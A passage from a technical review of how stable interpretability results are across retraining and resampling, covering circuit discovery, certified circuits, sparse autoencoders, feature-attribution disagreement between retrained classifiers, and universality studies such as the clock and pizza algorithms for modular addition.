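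The average circuit instability was 0.86 and the flip rate was 0.73. The most common claim was that the behaviour was located in early layers, and the second most common was that it was located in late layers. But much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which varied from 10 to 10,000 edges. About 18 per cent of all pairs combined a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, and the Jaccard index of such a pair cannot exceed 0.001.

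Among discovered circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. The discovered circuits were more stable overall, but the advantage comes from those with up to 200 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits produced more stable claims. A large random circuit touches nearly every part of the network, so the program describes it the same way each time. The flip rate can be low, then, because the claims are uninformative.

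Kappa was only 0.015, which shows that the circuits make different mistakes. They could do that even if they used the same mechanism when they succeed, so Mahale's conclusion that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and do not share one mechanism is too strong. Two circuits that are each right on 95 per cent of prompts must agree on at least 90 per cent, yet their kappa is about 0 if their errors fall on different prompts. In addition, a third of the circuits had just 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about half the time, which is about what random choice between the two names would give.

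The seed in this study determines which prompts the analysis samples and doesn't affect the network's weights. Holding it fixed lowered the flip rate only from 0.732 to 0.731, but the sample may still matter, because all the other choices still varied. Standardising the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 0.59.

### Better scores and different templates

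In June 2026, Wu, Tonin and Cevher replied in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that instability has several sources, which call for different remedies. One source is resampling, and they trace part of the resulting instability to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method multiplies the total change in an edge's activity by the average gradient, as though the activity changed by the same amount at every step.

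Suppose the activity rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the output rises by 1 per unit of activity, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the output rises by 5 per unit. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (1 + 5)/2 = 3, but the output actually rises by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The researchers' method, CEAP, gives 1.4 because it weights each gradient by the change in activity at that step. They prove that when several branches add up to an output, CEAP ranks them by how much freezing each one would change the output, and that EAP-IG can get this order wrong.

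On four language models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples of 1,000 prompts at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful. CEAP did not increase the overlap in every case, but where it did, the increase came from a more accurate score.

When rephrasing a prompt changes the explanation, the model itself may be computing the answer differently. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 for each prompt, and the circuits for subject-verb agreement formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. They argue that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over templates would give a more stable circuit by hiding a real difference. Edge overlap alone cannot settle this, so one would also have to run each group's circuits on the other group's prompts.

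A third kind of variation comes from the faithfulness score, which divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect. If the two effects differ by 0.04, the error is 5 per cent when the model's effect is 0.8 but 400 per cent when it is 0.01. Large errors on individual prompts can therefore result from the model's effect being small rather than from a bad circuit.

### Different circuits with one mechanism

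Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did run circuits on one another's prompts. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C D, some unrelated words and A B C again, the model should produce D. There were five conditions: four bands of word frequency, from rare to very common, and a mixture. They used three fresh sets of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

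Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But the edges specific to one frequency band also helped with words from the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands also left the computation intact, which is stronger evidence for a common mechanism than equal accuracy would be.

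To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks on a task where one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". In six of these networks, they confirmed by direct intervention that the two rules used different components. Their tests then detected a difference in function as well as in edges.

When they evaluate a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges, so a circuit can appear to work on new prompts because of edges it does not contain.

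These results conflict less with Mahale's than the two conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose its threshold to keep the circuits small and accurate, whereas Mahale's analyses included thousands of circuits too small to do the task. The search method matters too. At equal size, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the larger models, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for the method Bayat Makou and colleagues used. Their evidence comes mainly from one simple copying task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement. It does not rule out differences at particular word positions or between features within a component, but it does show that a low Jaccard index between two circuits of one model is not enough to infer two mechanisms.

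### Certified circuits

Higher stability counts as better measurement only if the explanation also holds up on new data or in a test that does not reward repetition. Fixing a random procedure's seed makes it repeat exactly without improving the explanation, and a method that always returned an empty circuit would also be perfectly stable.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, report some of the highest stability figures. For each class of images, their procedure deletes 60 per cent of the images at random, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final circuit includes only the neurons that appear in more than 95 per cent of these circuits. The procedure excludes neurons that appear in fewer than 5 per cent and abstains on the others.

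They ran the whole procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The average overlap between the final circuits was 0.973. But the seeds changed only the random deletions from the same images, and the researchers call the procedure "stable by construction". With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of a share near 95 per cent is about 0.7 percentage points, so only neurons very close to the threshold can cross it. The overlap shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough, but it isn't comparable to the 0.56 reported by Méloux and colleagues, because they redrew the data for each circuit.

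The procedure also has a mathematical guarantee for changes to the data, which in these settings covers adding, removing or replacing one image. The edited image remains after 40 per cent of the random deletions, so the edit can change a neuron's share by at most 40 percentage points. A neuron found in 96 per cent of circuits would still appear in at least 56 per cent. The paper states that the neuron's certified status cannot change, but this calculation shows only that the neuron would stay in a majority of circuits. Its share could fall below the 95 per cent threshold in a new run, and the procedure would then abstain.

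Anani and colleagues cite accuracy as evidence that their circuits are better as well as more stable. On ImageNet, the certified circuits identified their own class in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits and 78 per cent for the full network. They also beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 circuits. However, the crocodile circuit is tested only on pictures of crocodiles, so it would score 100 per cent even if it labelled every picture "crocodile". On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network only 7 per cent, so the circuits do not explain what the network does with those photographs.

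The results for GPT-2 are more persuasive. On three language tasks, ordinary and certified circuits both matched the full model's accuracy of 100 per cent, and the certified ones used 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. On images, when circuits were found again using a different collection of pictures of the same classes, certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones. This test changes the data, so it is more informative about the method than the comparison of seeds.

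Sparse autoencoders can likewise gain stability in more than one way. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, an older design that penalises activity produced more repeatable dictionaries than the main design, with 81 per cent stable features and almost no unstable ones. But its dictionaries were less accurate, explaining 83 per cent of the variance in the network's activity compared with 89 per cent for the main design. The researchers also built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed the activity nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. The reconstruction is the evidence of this dictionary's quality, because selecting features that recur makes stability almost automatic.

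If features recurred only because of how the autoencoder is trained, they should also recur in a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2, and the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The stability they found in the trained network therefore depends on something GPT-2 had learned.

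## Feature attributions across retrained classifiers

The theorem that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete needs only two models with opposite rankings. Experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces such pairs. The experiments below keep the explanation method fixed and change the model, and all of them use classifiers, not agents. If the method is deterministic, its noise floor is zero, so any difference between two attributions comes from the models. Some of that difference may only reflect differences in the models' behaviour.

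### What "equally good" leaves open

Two classifiers with the same accuracy *a* can disagree on up to 2(1 − *a*) of all inputs, because they may make their errors on different inputs. At 96 per cent accuracy, that is 8 per cent of inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* trained pools of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their accuracy averaged about 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of at most half a point, so two typical networks could disagree on at most 28 per cent of the photographs. But for up to about half of the photographs, at least two of all the networks close to the best one disagreed.

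A stricter control is to compare attributions only on inputs for which the models predict the same class, but the models may still compute different functions. Suppose a lender approves a loan if X₁ + 1.2X₁X₂ + 1.5X₃ is positive, where the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best linear approximation is X₁ + 1.5X₃, which gives the same decision for six of the eight possible applicants. If all three features are 1, both models approve the loan. The exact Shapley values are then 1.6, 0.6 and 1.5 for the lender's model and 1, 0 and 1.5 for the linear one. Both attributions are correct, although the top feature is X₁ for the lender's model and X₃ for the linear one.

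This also happens between models that differ only in their seed. *Position* (2026), which argues that scientific discovery needs identifying structure more than complex models, compared the gradients of such networks. Most of the true gradients were around 0.1, and in places the standard deviation between seeds was also more than 0.1 (a variance above 0.01). The networks' predictions on the observed data could still agree.

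The strictest condition is that the models compute the same function, with equal outputs for every possible input. Exact Shapley values would then be identical, because they depend only on the function and the background data. Some other methods could still give different results. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), for example, passes the output score back through the network's layers, so its result also depends on the internal weights. None of the experiments below establishes that its models compute the same function. Even the agents that Gross and colleagues matched for identical behaviour may compute different functions.

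### Two hundred fine-tuned language models

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a pretrained language model for each setting to sort texts into two classes. The random seed determined the order of the training texts, which neurons dropout switched off, and the starting weights of the final classification layer. To control for both accuracy and predicted class, they kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and explained only texts that all of these models labelled the same. They used LRP, a deterministic method that gives each word a score.

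For each text, they correlated every model's scores with the average scores of the other models and averaged these correlations. This gives higher values than comparing models in pairs, because averaging cancels out each model's peculiarities. If every pair has a correlation of r, the correlation with the average of many models is about √r. A result of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models.

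The first test used ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. All 100 models compared were perfectly accurate, and their attributions were nearly identical, with almost all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words made the attributions slightly less stable, and the difference was significant for all but one of the 80 texts.

The second test replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class the measure fell to about 0.7. Loncour and colleagues point out that random scores would give about 0, but this baseline is easy to exceed. No word in these texts is evidence for the class, and the models tended to give higher scores to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. They may share this pattern because they all started from the same pretrained network.

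The task had the largest effect. Attributions were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8 per cent accuracy) than for models that separated news reports from opinion pieces (about 96 per cent). The researchers suggest this is because the abstracts have a more distinctive vocabulary. But the press articles were also more than twice as long and in French, which required a different pretrained model, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. The ranking of the three effects by size also depends on the contrasts chosen, since shuffling ten words is a much smaller change than switching tasks.

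### Starting weights, data order and dropout

The 200 models shared their pretrained weights, so the experiment may understate how much attributions change when a network is trained from scratch. The study of stochasticity supports this concern. It varied the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout separately, with 100 networks for each, and then all three together. It used four attribution methods and measured the overlap between the top 5 to 25 per cent of features, comparing two networks only when they predicted the same class.

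On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and changing the starting weights, data order and dropout together gave similar results. Overlap was higher among networks that differed only in data order or dropout, but these results depend on the single set of starting weights that those networks shared.

The differences between the sources were smaller on images. The paper suggests that chance agreement is more likely there, because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 values. But the average overlap expected by chance is 10 per cent however many features there are, and the overlap varies less around that average when there are more features. The image networks also had a different architecture from the tabular ones, so the design cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the data, as the paper acknowledges.

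Coarser summaries of image attributions can be stable even when the maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores regions of images and correlates the scores between models. Most of these correlations, taken over many images, were highly stable when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds, but that does not guarantee a stable map for any single image.

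### The model's seed and the explainer's seed

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* uses networks to predict from weekly activity records whether a student will pass an online course. The explanation method, CEM, looks for a small change in the features that would reverse the prediction. For each of four courses, the researchers trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for 100 students. They then explained the best network's predictions five times, changing only the explainer's seed.

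The importance scores varied far more between networks than between repeated explanations, which were almost identical in two of the courses. In one course, the networks had an average balanced accuracy of 98 per cent, but time spent on videos in week 10 scored 0 for one network and 0.34 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study did not ensure that the networks made the same prediction for each student. But average accuracies were 93 to 98 per cent, so few students can have received opposite predictions from two networks, and such disagreements probably explain little of the variation.

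The explainer's seed had a small effect partly because CEM searches by optimisation and has little randomness. With the sampling methods LIME and SHAP, the explainer's seed also caused considerable variation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the explainer's seed had more effect than the model's mainly on the two larger datasets, which had about 45,000 people each (the smaller ones had 392 and 988). More training data should make retrained models more alike, but it should not reduce SHAP's own noise, because SHAP drew only 100 background examples in every case. On one of the large datasets, two explanations of one unchanged neural network had different top features in 43 per cent of comparisons.

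The thesis also tested *adversarial training*, which adds slightly altered examples designed to mislead the network. In one course, the share of features to which CEM gave any real importance fell from 18 to 5 per cent, and in several courses the scores varied less between seeds. Part of this reduction in variance may be automatic, because a feature that scores zero in every run has no variance. LIME and SHAP did not benefit, and in one small course their explanations became more variable.

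The thesis also presented 15 learning scientists with two models of the same architecture that both classified a student as struggling, but with slightly different explanations. Three of the scientists could not imagine this happening.

### Models from different families

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* tests whether a model's family affects its explanations more than its seed does. On each of 24 datasets, it trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression with three seeds. It kept only the test inputs for which all five models predicted the same class, an average of 68 per cent, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs. Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

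XGBoost (a boosted-tree program) and logistic regression made the same income predictions for 200 people in a census dataset, but their top three features differed in 99.5 per cent of cases. XGBoost's were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. The paper warns that a fairness audit would flag sex in one model but not the other. However, the relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so the XGBoost explanation may reflect sex indirectly.

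The paper attributes the gap to interactions between features. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its deviation from the average, so it cannot depend on any other feature. Trees can learn that one feature matters more when another is high, as in the lender's formula. The paper offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data whenever the target contains an interaction. It argues that two tree-based models end up with equal Shapley values because they agree on more and more inputs, but the same reasoning would give equal values to a tree and a linear model that agreed on every input. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the two families learn different functions that give the same class on the inputs compared.

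The size of the gap is also uncertain. The study used TreeSHAP, which is exact, on the tree-based models but KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, on logistic regression, so every SHAP comparison between the families also compared two versions of SHAP. With LIME for both families, on five datasets, the correlations were 0.658 and 0.580, a gap of only 0.078. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which is plausible, but using one method for both families may also have contributed.

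To rule out chance in training, the paper compared XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed. Their rankings had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation, so the paper concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap. A perfect correlation more likely means that the seed changed nothing, as with Caraker and colleagues' boosted trees when each tree used all the data. Logistic regression has a single best solution under the usual penalty on large weights, so retraining should not change it either. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that models trained on the same data can disagree if training is random and the model class is not convex, conditions that neural networks meet.

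In a further comparison, the paper included small neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a neural network and a model from another family did. The paper attributes this to starting weights and training order, and notes that its theory does not cover this result. This is the study's most relevant result for agents, whose policies are usually neural networks, and it weakens the claim in the title.

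The paper also proposes a *reliability score* for each input x. If k models predict the same class for x, the score is their average rank correlation over all pairs:

R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x)),

where φᵢ(x) is the attribution for model i, ρ is Spearman's correlation, and the sum runs over all pairs of models. The researcher tested it by computing R from four of the models and checking the fifth. When R was above 0.7, the fifth model agreed with a probability of 89.2 per cent; when R was below 0.5, the probability was 34.1 per cent. For one COMPAS defendant R was 0.38, and the paper suggests sending such a case to a human reviewer.

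The score requires several trained models, and the thresholds come from the same data as the test. Four of the five models were tree-based, so a high score may mostly show that similar algorithms agree.

### Predicting actions in driving scenes

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model that predict a car's action, such as steering left slowly, from a description of the surrounding traffic. The models classify recorded scenes and do not drive, so they are not agents. The boosted trees received data on the car and one other road user at a time, while the graph neural networks received the whole scene. The researchers kept models with at least 95 per cent of the best model's performance, which were all 100 boosted-tree models and 32 of the 116 graph networks.

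They measured agreement with *Kendall's W*. For m models that each rank n features, it is W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), where S measures how far the features' total ranks spread around their mean. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical. The paper treats 0 as the value for random rankings, but the expected value is 1/m. One can also convert W to an average rank correlation between pairs of models, (mW − 1)/(m − 1):

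| Models | W | Chance level | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 32 graph networks | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The graph networks' rankings were therefore almost unrelated. When the researchers included only predictions that identified the correct road user as the cause of the action, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the graph networks. The graph networks' increase may be an artefact. If W covered only the models that were right about a scene, it compared fewer models, which raises the level expected by chance, and that level is already 0.14 with seven models. The graph networks' highest value was exactly 1.00, which would be unsurprising if only one or two models were right about some scenes.

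Fleiss' kappa, a separate measure of agreement on which features were in the top k, was lower for the graph networks' correct predictions than for all their predictions. Spieker and colleagues cite a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half. Random choices of one feature out of 42 would then score 0.91, and random choices of five would score 0.58, because most features are outside both lists. That makes the kappa for the most influential features, which was between 0.6 and 0.9, less reassuring than they find it.

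The trees agreed more than the graph networks, but the type of model may not be the only reason. The two kinds of model received different inputs and had different sources of randomness. The trees trained on random subsets of the data and features, while the networks also started from random weights. Models with equal overall performance could also make different predictions in individual scenes.

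### Supplying reasons during training

If the labels alone allow many explanations, a developer could also train the model on which part of each input justifies its label. Tao and Shokri (2025) did this in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, using images with a small region marked as the reason for the label. Their training alternates between two stages. The first is ordinary training on the labels. In the second, the network processes a copy of the image with everything outside the marked region blanked out. A small added layer then learns to make the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the copy.

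They trained 10 networks in each setting and measured how often two of them gave the same prediction on test images. An older method, which penalises the network when its gradients do not match the supplied reason, served as a comparison:

| Task | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn foxes and cats | 50 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.927 |
| Drawn foxes and cats | 100 | 0.589 | 0.470 | 0.924 |
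| Drawn foxes and cats | 500 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.944 |
| Triangles pointing up or down | 50 | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.949 |
| Two species of bird | 60 | 0.584 | 0.753 | 0.870 |

All the tasks have two classes, so random guesses would agree half the time. Supplying reasons through the gradient penalty lowered agreement in three of the five settings. More labels also raised agreement, but networks trained on 500 images still agreed less than two-stage networks trained on 50.

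Higher accuracy alone does not explain the gain. With 50 images of foxes and cats, the two-stage networks were right about 75 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, two of them would have agreed on about 63 per cent of the images, but they agreed on 93 per cent. A typical pair therefore gave the same wrong answer on about 21 per cent of the images.

These figures measure agreement between predictions, but models can make the same decision for different reasons, as the lender's example shows. Tao and Shokri checked the reasons indirectly, using new images that follow the same rule, rather than comparing attributions, because they consider many popular attribution methods unreliable. In these drawings, foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones, so they removed the bodies and tested the networks on the triangles and circles alone. After training on 50 drawings,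 the two-stage networks were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for networks trained only on labels. This is good evidence that the supplied reasons had an effect, but two networks could both rely on the shape of the head and still give different weights to its parts.

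## Internal mechanisms across retrained networks

Two networks that both distinguish foxes from cats by head shape can detect that shape with different features and circuits. *Universality* is the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. The networks below learned arithmetic, text, geography or images, and none of them is an agent.

### Features that recur

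Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several image classifiers from different random starting weights and correlated the activity of each neuron in one network with that of each neuron in another. Many neurons had a close counterpart, but some had none. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality as a hypothesis after finding curve detectors, computed by similar circuits, in the early layers of many image models.

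Olsson and colleagues (2022) similarly found *induction heads* in language models of many sizes. An induction head is a type of *attention head*, a component that, at each position in a text, assigns weights to the positions so far and copies information from them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence.

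Researchers can find an expected feature in every network and still know little about the rest of each network. To compare whole mechanisms, they used small mathematical tasks, for which they could list the possible features from theory.

### Networks that compose group elements

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of a *group*, a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition or multiplication. One of their groups contains the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must predict the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. Another group contains the 113 numbers on a dial, combined by adding around the dial.

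Mathematicians can replace each element of a group with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. They call such a set of matrices a representation. Here it is called a *matrix representation*, because "representation" elsewhere means a pattern of activity. Each finite group has a finite list of basic matrix representations. Apart from a trivial one, the group of 120 reorderings has six: one that uses only the numbers 1 and −1, two with 4-by-4 matrices, two with 5-by-5 matrices and one with 6-by-6 matrices.

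Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks work in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the correct answer.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when c is correct.

A 12-hour dial shows why this works. Its simplest matrices are rotations by 30° per hour, and the diagonal of a rotation by θ adds up to 2 cos θ. For 10 + 3, the correct answer, 1, leaves a rotation of 360° and scores 2, while the candidate 2 leaves 330° and scores 1.73. Rotations of 150° per hour work equally well. The correct answer still scores 2, but the candidate 2 scores −1.73, and the runners-up are 6 and 8. If a network adds both scores, the correct answer scores 4 and the next best only 2, so learning several matrix representations is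 useful.

In one network trained on the 120 reorderings, two of the six matrix representations accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the output scores. When the researchers removed the matrix product for one of these two from the network's activity, the loss rose from almost 0 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 that random guessing gives.

They then repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each for two architectures, and on 50 seeds for the group of 120 reorderings. The proposed algorithm fitted all the networks, but the matrix representations they learned varied with the seed. The networks most often learned the representation with 1 and −1 and one of the 4-by-4 pair. Some learned other representations, or more than two, and none learned the 6-by-6 one. The 5-by-5 matrices appeared fairly often, so simplicity did not fully predict which representations a network would learn.

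Chughtai and colleagues used these results to distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. Under *strong universality*, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under *weak universality*, common principles underlie the models, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They considered their results compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

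The evidence for the weak form depends on whether the common algorithm was identified correctly, which later work disputed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) found no sign that networks trained on reorderings multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of 1 and −1. It explained their activity by *cosets*, which are equal-sized blocks of the group, such as the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place. It argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits this account.

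In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed and proposed an explanation that combines the two. They also applied a stricter test, that a correct explanation should let a program prove a network is accurate without trying every input. For the 120 reorderings, their program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The other 55 per cent of networks may compute the answer differently, or their weights may be too noisy for a tight proof, so it remains unproven that all the networks share one algorithm.

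The evidence against strong universality doesn't depend on this dispute. All three papers found that a network's weights concentrate on a few of the basic matrix representations, and Chughtai and colleagues found that the selection varied across their 50 seeds.

### Three levels of convergence

These results show that two networks can match in one respect and differ in another. It helps to separate three levels:

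- **The algorithm.** Both networks carry out the same steps, whichever features they use to do so.
- **The features, up to a change of coordinates.** Both networks hold the same information in the same arrangement, although it may lie along different directions of activity.
- **The components.** Each attention head or neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other that does the same job.

Suppose one network places the 12 hours on a circle in steps of 30° and another places them in steps of 150°. The networks use the same algorithm with different features, and no rotation of the activity can turn one arrangement into the other. The centered kernel alignment (CKA) of the two arrangements is exactly 0. Each hour also has different nearest neighbours in the two networks. For example, 12 lies next to 11 and 1 in the first network and next to 5 and 7 in the second. A researcher who used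 only these measures would conclude that the networks have nothing in common.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the first two levels and found that only the algorithm matched across networks. Researchers dispute whether even the algorithm is always the same.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition on a dial with 59 numbers. They described two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

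The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. Adding the angles requires multiplying the inputs' coordinates, which a transformer can do with its attention heads.

The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre determines the sum, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle. The score is the clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1, but the factor is 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. For directly opposite inputs, such as 4 and 10, the midpoint is the centre and the factor is 0.

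With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but many come close, so a pizza network needs several circles with different steps. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network was 33 per cent accurate when restricted to a single circle and 91 per cent accurate with three.

Two metrics distinguish the algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way, as they should if the network only uses the midpoint. It was 99 per cent for a typical pizza network and 33 per cent for a typical clock network. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among sums with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all sums. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

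Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its settings. The researchers varied how strongly the attention heads could respond to the input. Strong attention led to the clock algorithm and weak attention to the pizza algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Most of the contrast is therefore between networks with different settings rather than networks trained alike.

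The contrast also covers only the networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which by the researchers' criterion were 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The researchers left detailed analysis of the others for later. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), however, describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of this task. Part of the difference may come from the strict criterion, which could reject a network whose circles are mixed together in the directions tested.

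McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later looked for a common description of the networks' method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, because each remainder leaves a set of candidates and only 10 is in both sets. The theorem uses divisors of the dial's size, but networks also solve the task when that size is prime. According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle then narrows the answer to an approximate set, the numbers that lie close together on that circle, and the network combines several circles to find one number.

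Clocks and pizzas both fit this template, but so might many other methods. Sun and Toneva proved that any two networks with the same outputs share an interpretation if the description is coarse enough. The template is more informative than such a description because it makes a testable prediction that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size. The measured numbers closely followed a logarithmic curve for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned placement of the inputs, which uses every possible circle.

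In December 2025 the same group made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that supposed clock networks compute much the same thing as pizza networks. They start from the observation that the input to a neuron in the first layer after attention is well approximated by

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θₐ and θ_b are the inputs' angles on a circle and φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. If φ = ψ, this equals

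(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

The terms in brackets are twice the midpoint's coordinates. The activity of all the neurons for that circle then depends only on the midpoint, and their joint activity forms a filled disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are independent, the joint activity preserves both angles and forms a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the activity of the clock algorithm.

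The researchers trained 703 networks with one hidden layer, though the paper gives this number both as the total for four architectures and as the number for each. The neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close, as they should if φ = ψ, and this pattern was almost the same with and without ordinary attention. A network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock also formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Only networks that received the two inputs side by side formed a torus, which becomes the disc when flattened.

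Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. The evidence now favours one algorithm with variants over two unrelated ones, at least for networks with circles. But the disc describes only one stage of the computation, and the large difference in gradient symmetricity shows that networks with and without ordinary attention still differ. Retrained networks also do not share the same features, because under the template chance determines which circles each network learns.

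### Attention heads in retrained language models

Comparing components is a stricter test. Bali, Stanley and colleagues applied it to language models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (February 2026). They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style transformer, each several times with only the seed changed. Variants with two, four or eight layers had 50 runs each, and those with 12 layers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, had five each.

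For each prompt, an attention head produces a table of the weights that every position assigns to the positions before it and to itself. The tables refer to positions in the text, so researchers can compare them across networks without aligning any coordinates. A head's stability score comes from four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's table and the table of a head in the same layer of another run.
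2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a variant with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the missing counterparts had not simply moved to other layers.

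The scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. Attention weights are never negative, and the first position can only attend to itself, so even very different heads have some similarity. If one head spreads its weight evenly over all positions so far and another attends only to the current position, the cosine of their tables is 0.68 for a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 for one of 50. Bali and colleagues attribute the sharp decrease in stability with longer prompts to more varied interactions between tokens, but the chance level probably falls as well.

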